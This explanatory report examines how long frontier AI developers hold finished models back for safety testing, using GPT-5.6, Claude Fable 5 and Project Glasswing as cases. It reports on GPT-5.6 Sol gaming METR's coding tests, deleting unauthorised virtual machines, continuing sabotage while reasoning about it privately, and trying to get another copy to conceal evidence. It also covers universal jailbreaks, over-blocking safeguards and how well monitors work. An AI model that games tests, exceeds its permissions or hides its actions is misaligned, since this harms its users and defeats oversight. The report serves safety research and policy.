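# Holding Back Frontier AI Models for Safety Testing: Benefits and Costs of Delay

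## What does it mean to hold a finished AI model back?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. When training ends, the company can release the model quickly or hold it back while staff test it further and strengthen its safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, using classifiers to screen its inputs and outputs, and monitoring. The holding period is the time between the model becoming usable inside the company and its release to the public.

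A long holding period gives testers time to find and fix flaws before they can harm customers. But it also means that outsiders work with weaker models than the developer does and learn later what the new one can do. The choice has become pressing. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

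### From training to public release

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse dangerous requests. The result is a set of learned numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

In practice, company staff start using a model before its training ends. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes an example from the safety report that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6. The company gave its staff several snapshots of the model during late-stage training, and more and more of them adopted it. OpenAI also used a pre-final version of GPT-5.5 internally. A "finished" model is therefore one that staff can use for real work, even if engineers are still adjusting it.

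The next stage is internal deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject the word "exclusively" because it leaves out models that customers can already buy but that also write training code, generate training data and run evaluations inside the company. That objection is sound for mapping internal risk, but the narrower definition is more useful here because withholding concerns whether a model is available outside the company.

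The model that staff use may differ considerably from the one customers eventually get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and internal systems that can execute code on company servers or launch training runs. Customers get metered and logged access to a model with refusal training and content filters. During the same months, the developer does pre-release testing: evaluations of dangerous abilities, audits, and adversarial testing, in which people look for jailbreaks (inputs that bypass the model's safeguards).

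Many models then pass through a limited release, which gives access to chosen partners, testers or agencies but not to the public. OpenAI, for example, recently spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 and its safeguards, then opened the model to a small group of trusted partners and planned general availability "in the coming weeks". Public release is the last stage, when ordinary customers can use the model through a product or a programming interface, or download it.

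Some finished models are never released. Anthropic wrote in a 2026 risk report that it had no current plans to release a model it called only "Model 2", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). For models that are released, the wait usually lasts weeks or months. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

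The developer's own executives make most decisions about whether to hold a model back. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, gave the final decision to the chief executive and a designated officer. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Governments can also influence these decisions. OpenAI began the GPT-5.6 preview with selected partners because the US government asked it to.

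A long hold does not prove that a company tested its model carefully. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, lists other work needed to turn a usable model into a public one, including user interfaces, arrangements with cloud partners, legal review, and extra training for things like slide design. Competition is another reason to hold a model back. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep their strongest models internal partly to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs to copy some of its abilities.

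### Why the wait matters more than it did

OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023, and said it spent that time on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. Anthropic also seems to have held back an early system. Stix and colleagues cite an employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. During those months, the public mainly missed out on a better chatbot.

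In 2026, developers use models internally while holding them back from the public. They increasingly practise automated AI research, which means using AI models to develop better ones. Amodei has said that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude", a remark that Kwon and Casper quote in arguing that internal deployment shapes what the public later receives. Taken far enough, automated AI research becomes recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each model speeds up the development of a more capable successor. Amodei said on 30 November that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention, though they might "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Even with a partial loop, a developer that holds a model back for six months may have a better one by the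 time it releases the first.

The internal–public gap is the difference between a developer's best internal model and the best one it has released. It can be measured in time, as the number of months the public is behind (the calendar gap), or in ability, as how much higher the internal model scores or what it can do that the public one cannot (the capability gap). The research group Epoch AI uses both units to measure a different gap, between the best downloadable models and the best closed ones. Since January 2026, the downloadable models have trailed by four months on average, or 8 points on Epoch's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That is roughly two points a month. If progress were twice as fast, the same four-month lag would amount to 16 points.

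Patel expects this to happen between internal and public models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was already improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

The gap closes as soon as the developer releases any equally capable model, even if the original is still held back. The holding period applies only to the original model, so it never ends if that model is never released.

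### Harm before release

Most AI companies' safety policies were built around the release of a model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, explains the problem with this approach. Car makers crash-test their cars before selling them, toy makers check for choking hazards, and makers of medical devices run clinical trials. Testing before sale suits products that mainly endanger the people who use them, because they do little harm until they are sold.

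An AI model can hurt people who have never used it, even while it is still on the developer's servers. Thieves can steal the weights, employees can misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons, and the model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's examples of misalignment are a model that sabotages further AI research, copies its own weights off the company's hardware, or gathers human supporters by persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen during training. A test shortly before launch comes too late to prevent any of it. METR prefers to compare AI models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society requires strong security long before anyone deploys them.

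METR still considers testing before release likely necessary, though insufficient. It says such testing can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by outside users and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. It also asks developers to test earlier (at a minimum, before widespread internal use), protect model weights better, monitor what happens inside the company, and disclose how they manage these risks.

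METR's January 2025 argument about where a release gate cannot help is hard to fault, but it does not estimate how likely any of the harms is, and METR cited no incident in which one had occurred. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, has since attributed some of the industry's most serious safety incidents to unreleased models, and reports that many staff doubt the strongest of these models can be released safely.

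### Which harms count against waiting

A model that is dangerous inside the company remains dangerous there after customers get access, so METR's point is not a case for quick release.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in March and must choose between releasing it in April and releasing it in August. The cost of waiting is a difference between two futures:

cost of delay = expected harm if released in August − expected harm if released in April

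Lost benefits count as harm here. Any harm that is equally likely and equally bad in both futures cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. For example, someone could steal the weights from the developer's servers in June whether or not the public has had the model since April, so the mere possibility of theft comes from having the model at all. The same goes for an accident in which the model, working as a research agent, damages the company's systems. Charnock and colleagues' point about definitions matters here because engineers keep using a model for privileged work after it goes on sale.

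The remaining effects come from outsiders' lack of access. Customers go without the model's help, and independent researchers cannot find the faults that the developer's testers missed. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap also makes it more likely that AI capabilities outpace society's ability to understand and react to them. Part of that risk comes from secrecy, which is a separate choice, because a developer can publish what a model can do without releasing it. METR gives the example of image generators that can produce photorealistic fakes of any scene. People who know that such a tool exists can distrust what they see, even if they have no access to it.

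Theft and accidents matter when comparing holding a model back with releasing it only if waiting changes how likely or how harmful they are. A thief may gain more from a model that nobody else has than from one already on the market. After a release, outside users might report a fault in time for staff to fix it before it causes trouble internally. Release also creates new risks, such as jailbreaks and distillation through customer accounts, so waiting can be a net benefit. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That is true, but the internal copy can still be stolen or cause accidents after the model is released.

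### Delaying release, internal use or training

A developer can decide separately whether to release a model to the public and whether to use it to build the next model, but much of the public argument treats these as one decision. Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous when it helps build its own successor, because if the monitors cannot catch it helping someone make a bioweapon, nobody should trust them to detect it poisoning the next model's training data. One objection is that part of the danger in public release comes from anonymous users who deliberately attack the safeguards, whereas a company can vet its engineers. Even if Patel is right, it follows only that the company should stop using the model for that work, which it could do while still keeping the model from the public. Patel also proposes requiring at least 90 days of public release before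 a model may help build its successor. That proposal depends on the further claim that public exposure makes the later internal use safer.

Anthropic delayed all of these things in the autumn of 2026, and the delays left different risks in place. When it paused general release, its staff could still use its existing models, so theft, insider misuse and misaligned action all remained possible. It also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times. That kind of delay gives insiders fewer chances to misuse a model and the model fewer chances to misbehave, but the weights still exist. METR had pointed out that a company can end the risks of public or internal use by stopping the use, but a trained model remains a target for thieves even if no one runs it.

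Delaying training is the only kind of delay that leaves no new model to steal. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and used the time to shift staff towards security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. ABC News reported that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down enough to get through the most dangerous period.

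The same essay introduced a waiting period, a time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to build its successor. This differs from a holding period because it restricts one internal use of the model, not its public release. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry, and Anthropic adopted 14. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research continues during the wait with the best model already in service. A company could follow Anthropic's rule, start using its new model to build the successor on the fifteenth day, and still keep the model from the public for a year.

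## What does more testing before release achieve?

The argument for a long holding period depends on how developers use the extra weeks. They measure the model's abilities, attack its safeguards, look for signs of misalignment, let outsiders check the results and fix the problems they find. More time helps some of this work a lot but barely helps the rest. Unusually detailed records of this work exist for two models launched in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

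### Measuring what a model can do

A low test score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Evaluators therefore spend time on elicitation, which means varying the prompts, tools and computing time to get the best performance they can from the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), even these results are only a lower bound, because further training, longer runs or better supporting software might bring out more. On ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to turn real software vulnerabilities into working attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, solved 24.9% of the tasks with a two-hour limit and 33.7% with six hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). Stopping at two hours would have understated the six-hour score by about a quarter.

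A longer testing window also allows slower kinds of tests. OpenAI relies heavily on four sets of questions about laboratory work to judge whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. GPT-5.6 exceeded the company's warning level on three of them. OpenAI suspects that two of those three are saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. On both, the best of the new models scored slightly below the older GPT-5.5, which may be noise. OpenAI treated the whole GPT-5.6 family as high-risk in biology anyway, but said that laboratory studies might still change its assessment. Those studies measure how much a model helps people do laboratory work, and they take far longer than a question set. Extra time before release would be better spent on them than on rerunning the saturated questions.

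METR (2026) ran into a different problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the tests it was supposed to pass without seeing. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Sol's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

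| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Transformer notes that the lowest would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. METR, an outside evaluator, still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it relied on other benchmark scores shared by Sol's developer, OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

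More time would have helped the measurement only partly. METR could have closed the loopholes, rerun the tasks and varied the instructions, since it believes the wording of prompts affects how often models cheat. But testing a model that works for days at a stretch requires tasks that last for days, and a longer testing window doesn't help with that unless somebody writes them.

### Attacking the safeguards

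Adversarial testers prioritize finding universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned. OpenAI worries less about narrow jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and the effort grows rapidly if an attacker needs a new jailbreak for each exchange.

Some of this search is automated. Before the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (measured in units of Nvidia's older A100 chip) to run software that searches for universal jailbreaks. The best jailbreak it found barely reduced the model's hacking ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that, with blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks while jailbroken and 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the same jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI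 strengthened the safeguards.

That is a measured gain from testing, though the zero applies to only one attack. Calendar time is also a poor measure of testing effort. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would complete 700,000 GPU-hours in about three days, so a developer that pays for more chips can quickly run much of the automated attack testing that would otherwise take weeks.

Human testing is harder to speed up. Four private organisations spent more than a month attacking GPT-5.6, starting on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked in several rounds, reporting jailbreaks and attacking again after OpenAI had improved the system. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking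 ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's earlier test of GPT-5.5 also found a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

Two more rounds of testing would presumably have produced two more batches of patched jailbreaks. Whether they would have made the model safer depends on whether each jailbreak was taking longer to find than the last, and OpenAI has not published those times. Neither company expects to eliminate jailbreaks entirely. Anthropic wrote at the launch of Fable 5 that it wants any remaining universal jailbreaks to be slow and costly enough for it to catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

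If the goal is to make attacks take more effort, testers need enough time to measure that effort. Anthropic's external bug bounty, which pays people for the faults they report, ran for over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without producing a universal jailbreak. That result is encouraging, but Anthropic would need a longer test to learn whether a determined group could find one in 2,000 hours or 20,000. If testers find a jailbreak on the first afternoon, however, the developer has learned most of what it needs to know about its defences and should spend the time repairing them.

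### Looking for misalignment

An alignment audit checks for behaviour such as deception, sabotage or unauthorised actions. Anthropic ran an automated assessment on the model behind Fable 5 and found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8.

OpenAI uses a method called deployment simulation to forecast how behaviour will change when a new model is released. OpenAI takes past conversations between users and an older model, deletes the last answer from each, and has the new model write a replacement. Another model labels the replacements for bad behaviour, and the resulting rates are compared with the older model's. OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5, whose real behaviour it already knew, and the estimated rates of misaligned behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

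The company did the same with its own staff's coding sessions. Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, though the rate stayed low. Monitoring of real internal use showed a similar increase. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work.

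A longer period of internal use helps because staff give the model long jobs with real files and credentials, so rare failures have more chances to occur before release. However, the resulting accidents affect real machines. OpenAI also warns that its staff's traffic differs too much from the public's to directly measure safety after release.

Extra weeks of testing help much less when a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, found that Sol mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may suspect tests less often, or it may keep its suspicions out of the reasoning that evaluators can read. In one of Apollo's assessments, Sol was completely wrong about the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples. So a model's guess about the purpose of a test can make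 it behave oddly, whether the guess is right or wrong.

AISI had the same difficulty. It gave Sol safety research to do and found no confirmed sabotage. It then gave Sol tasks in which sabotage had already begun, and Sol actively continued it in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those cases, it reasoned about the sabotage privately without telling the user. Sol showed awareness of being in a test in 3.2% of the first set of runs and 9% of the second. Another month of testing would make the 1% figure more precise, but it would not show how Sol behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Deployment simulation is more promising because it uses genuine conversations, and OpenAI saw almost no reasoning about tests in it. That improvement came from a better method, which may well take time to develop, but a developer can do that work before the next model exists.

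METR finds Sol's bad behaviour reassuring because the cheating was obvious, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents inside the company, which OpenAI then reported. Worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. Some of the incidents OpenAI reported already show signs of this, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR says a traditional evaluation before release cannot determine whether a model is hiding misbehaviour, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. More time with the usual access would not provide that.

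### Outside testers' time and access

There is little public evidence on how long outside testers get, and the available figures are hard to compare. The private teams had more than a month with GPT-5.6. Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and other organisations spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026). But Anthropic also wrote that AISI had made progress towards one in a "brief initial testing window".

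AISI made progress towards a jailbreak in a brief window and found actual jailbreaks in a long one, but the difference can't be attributed to time alone because the models and safeguards also differed. When testing GPT-5.6, AISI could see the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and live feedback on what the classifiers had flagged, none of which real attackers have. Since the jailbreaks often took only hours, the depth of access probably mattered more than the number of weeks. OpenAI's private testers had similar access, and many had already attacked its earlier models.

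METR received the final version of Sol, another version that OpenAI called "railfree", and the model's raw reasoning. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

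Testers can also lose access from one model to the next, and a longer holding period does not help testers without access. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that in September 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI's testing before release, although AISI had been able to test Mythos 5.

### The suspension and return of Fable 5

Anthropic had already held back one model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it gave the model only to a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, through Project Glasswing, and said wider release would have to wait for stronger safeguards. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

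On 9 June it released one underlying model under two names. The public got Fable 5, with classifiers that route risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

The US government then learned of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

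The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own weaker models. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this finding, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report can repeat the comparison.

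Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique, not jailbreaks in general. Anthropic says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

The repair made the product worse for some legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not give a number. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the model's return, people complained about blocked answers to basic biology questions and tighter limits on coding.

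Some of this over-blocking is deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless, so that a small breach lets through only requests in this "safety margin", not dangerous ones. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and says the Amazon jailbreak fell within it. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale that gives the lowest rating to jailbreaks that take attackers no further than existing tools. The Amazon finding would presumably get that rating, though Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute.

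### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. The public got it 13 days later, on 9 July. OpenAI said a limited release was not its preferred way to launch models. Officials had by then been previewing the model for about a month, roughly as long as a June executive order envisages for voluntary sharing.

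The delay gave several groups more time to test the model. CAISI did additional testing while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The private testers had 36 days before public release, instead of the 23 they would have had with an immediate launch. The partner companies tried the model on real work, and OpenAI wanted to learn from them whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether they got in the way of legitimate users.

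OpenAI published a safety report, which it calls a system card, at the start of the preview in June and another at the end in July. The risk ratings did not change. All three models remained "High" in cybersecurity and biology, and below that level in the ability to improve AI systems. The July card adds findings from AISI and the private testers. These include the series of universal jailbreaks, perhaps the most important thing for an outsider to know about the safeguards. The fix that cut the automated attack's success rate from 10% to zero is in both cards, so it came before the preview and does not count as a benefit of the delay.

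The score for OpenAI's cyber monitor, which reads conversations and blocks dangerous ones, barely changed between the June and July cards. The monitor caught 81.6% of deliberately difficult test examples in June and 80.6% in July. The biology figure was 94.8% both times. The scores for how well the models themselves refuse dangerous biology requests were also identical, which suggests that OpenAI worked on the defences around the models and did not change the models.

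Those defences seem to have become stricter. At the public launch, OpenAI announced a "more conservative approach" to attackers who adapt. It said Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It admitted they would also hinder some legitimate users, and offered those users a button to retry a blocked request on a weaker model. Neither point appears among the main findings of the June card. But the tenfold figure compares Sol with older models, so it does not show how much OpenAI tightened the safeguards during the 13 days.

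On this evidence, the preview led to fixes for known jailbreaks, probably some stricter blocking, and a fuller public account of the model's weaknesses. The public record does not show that it made new jailbreaks harder to find.

### Repair and retesting

AISI found some of its jailbreaks within hours. Fixing a jailbreak can take much longer, because a filter that blocks an attack tends to block legitimate work that resembles the attack. The weeks after Fable 5's launch show what Anthropic might have done if it had held the model back longer.

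Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. It said it wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad. On 7 August, 59 days after launch, it introduced an update that cut biology-related handovers by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). If Anthropic had waited, healthcare workers and students might have had that version on the first day. But the company would have had to tune it without seeing which harmless questions real customers ask, so the same work could have taken longer.

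Another safeguard limited help with building frontier language models, and Anthropic at first applied it without telling users. Willison quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, "which takes time to get right", while hidden ones allowed a quicker launch. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and changed it. Because the developer itself says that speed led to a worse design, this is better evidence for a longer hold than anything an outsider could infer from the launch date.

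A repaired model also needs broad retesting, since improving one behaviour can worsen another. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to refuse fewer harmless biology questions than its predecessors. Sol handled 98.9% of them without an unnecessary refusal, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. But on the most dangerous biology questions, the share of safe answers fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. A retest limited to unnecessary refusals would have shown only the improvement. If the fault is deception, METR's worry also applies to the retest, because a clean result may mean that training removed the behaviour or that it taught the model to hide it.

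### Too little testing, or too few users?

The suspension of Fable 5 three days after launch could mean that Anthropic tested it for too short a time, or equally that wide use reveals faults that testers miss. A fault that appears once in a million conversations will probably escape a test of 100,000 but soon turn up in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Neither account fits the Amazon jailbreak very well. Researchers at a company that belonged to Project Glasswing found it while deliberately looking for a way around the safeguards. Anthropic could have asked such a team to attack Fable 5 before launch, without involving the public. This supports bringing in more testers during the holding period, but it does not show that the existing testers needed more weeks. Those testers were mainly looking for universal jailbreaks, and they might have found this narrow one in May and considered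 it unimportant.

The episode was also a dispute about what counts as a failure. On 12 June Anthropic argued that a narrow potential jailbreak should not lead to a recall, and that holding the whole industry to such a strict standard would stop essentially all new releases. Anthropic was defending its own product, but AISI's results support its argument. If testers can find universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round, a rule against releasing any model with a jailbreak would keep it off the market however long OpenAI tested it. A workable rule needs limits on how serious a jailbreak may be and how easy it may be to find.

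GPT-5.6 is even harder to learn from, because there was no release without the 13-day preview to compare it with. If few problems appeared in the weeks after 9 July, that could mean that the extra testing worked or that the model would have been safe to release on 26 June. Developers could make such cases easier to learn from by publishing when testers found each serious flaw, how many hours it took them and what access they had. A short hold would look reckless if the same teams kept finding serious flaws in the fifth and sixth weeks, but if they found nearly all of them in the first few days, the later weeks would be useful only for fixing them.

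Wide use has a clearer advantage in finding safeguards that block too much. Customers routinely ask Fable 5 to interpret blood tests or debug ordinary web pages, but a hired attacker has little reason to. A limited release to about 20 companies catches some wrongly blocked requests but will miss many that matter to students, patients and small firms.

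## Does holding a model back protect the public from misuse?

A developer may have a reason to keep holding a model back even after its testers stop finding new problems. A model that finds security flaws in software helps both the people who maintain the software and criminals. If the maintainers get the model first, they can repair the flaws before criminals have the same tool. This head start matters only if some attackers would get past a public model's safeguards, which is realistic given that AISI broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of testing.

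The defenders' head start is the time between defenders getting an ability and attackers getting a similar one from any source. Attackers can get it from the developer's own release, a rival's product, a stolen copy or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. The earliest of these ends the head start:

head start = first date on which attackers have a similar ability − date on which defenders get it

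Suppose a developer gives defenders a model in April and releases it to the public in October. If a rival releases an equally capable and poorly guarded model in July, defenders get a three-month head start, and holding the first model until October does not extend it. If the developer gives no defenders access during the hold, they get no head start.

Repairs also take time, because someone has to confirm the flaw, report it, write a fix and release it, and then users have to install it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that, by convention, people who find a flaw publish it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix appears if the maintainers produce one sooner. A head start much shorter than that would end before many maintainers had finished their repairs.

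### Claude Mythos Preview

The fullest trial of this idea so far is Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview. *Beware delaying public deployment* says the company began using a first version internally on 24 February 2026. On 7 April it announced the model and launched Project Glasswing, a limited release to more than 40 organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. It reports that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in every browser and operating system, and that Anthropic feared attackers would exploit the model after a broad release.

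In May Anthropic added that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. So the hold was meant to give partners time to repair software and Anthropic time to build better safeguards.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. A week later it released Fable 5, the first model of this class that ordinary customers could use (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). That was 105 days after internal use began. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, a less restricted twin of Fable 5, as an upgrade to Mythos Preview (Constellation Research, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). Apart from the suspension in June, Anthropic has kept both lines going. In November it released Mythos 5.2, which it says is better at finding vulnerabilities and, in controlled tests,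 less likely to escape from a closed test environment, or sandbox (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

Since June, Anthropic has withheld hacking ability from the public rather than a whole model. Fable 5 has filtered risky cybersecurity requests since its launch, and in October Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described safeguards on its public models that "block most cyber work". Most customers therefore don't have to wait, but security staff outside the company's access programmes still do.

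### What the partners found and fixed

By 22 May, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before.

Mozilla provides the best evidence that the model led to repairs. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Extra effort or changes in the code may explain part of the difference, but its size suggests that the model itself mattered.

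By October the reported totals were much larger. Anthropic said Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. The totals include every flaw found, whether or not it has been fixed. They come from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate could be too high if the partners with the most to report were also the most likely to reply.

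Outsiders can check only the fixes to open-source software, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software without announcing it. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of what its models find in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, analysed the dashboard's figures for May.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
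|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known fixes | 97 | 629 |
| Fixes as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The share of reports with a known fix doubled in 164 days but is still low. Maintainers released 532 fixes in that time, about three a day. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to deal with the other 4,458 reports. Some of those reports will turn out to be wrong, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 total reports directly to maintainers without an independent check.

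Reviewing, reporting and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them. In May, Anthropic said that serious bugs found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. On its November dashboard, Anthropic called human review "the rate limiting step" and said that reviewers had confirmed many further bugs that nobody had yet had time to report.

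VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counted only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and called the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared this count with the figure of 629 and found that VulnCheck had used only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. The higher figure also includes fixes that maintainers released without answering the report. It is the better measure of repairs, because a fix protects users whether or not anyone replied to Anthropic.

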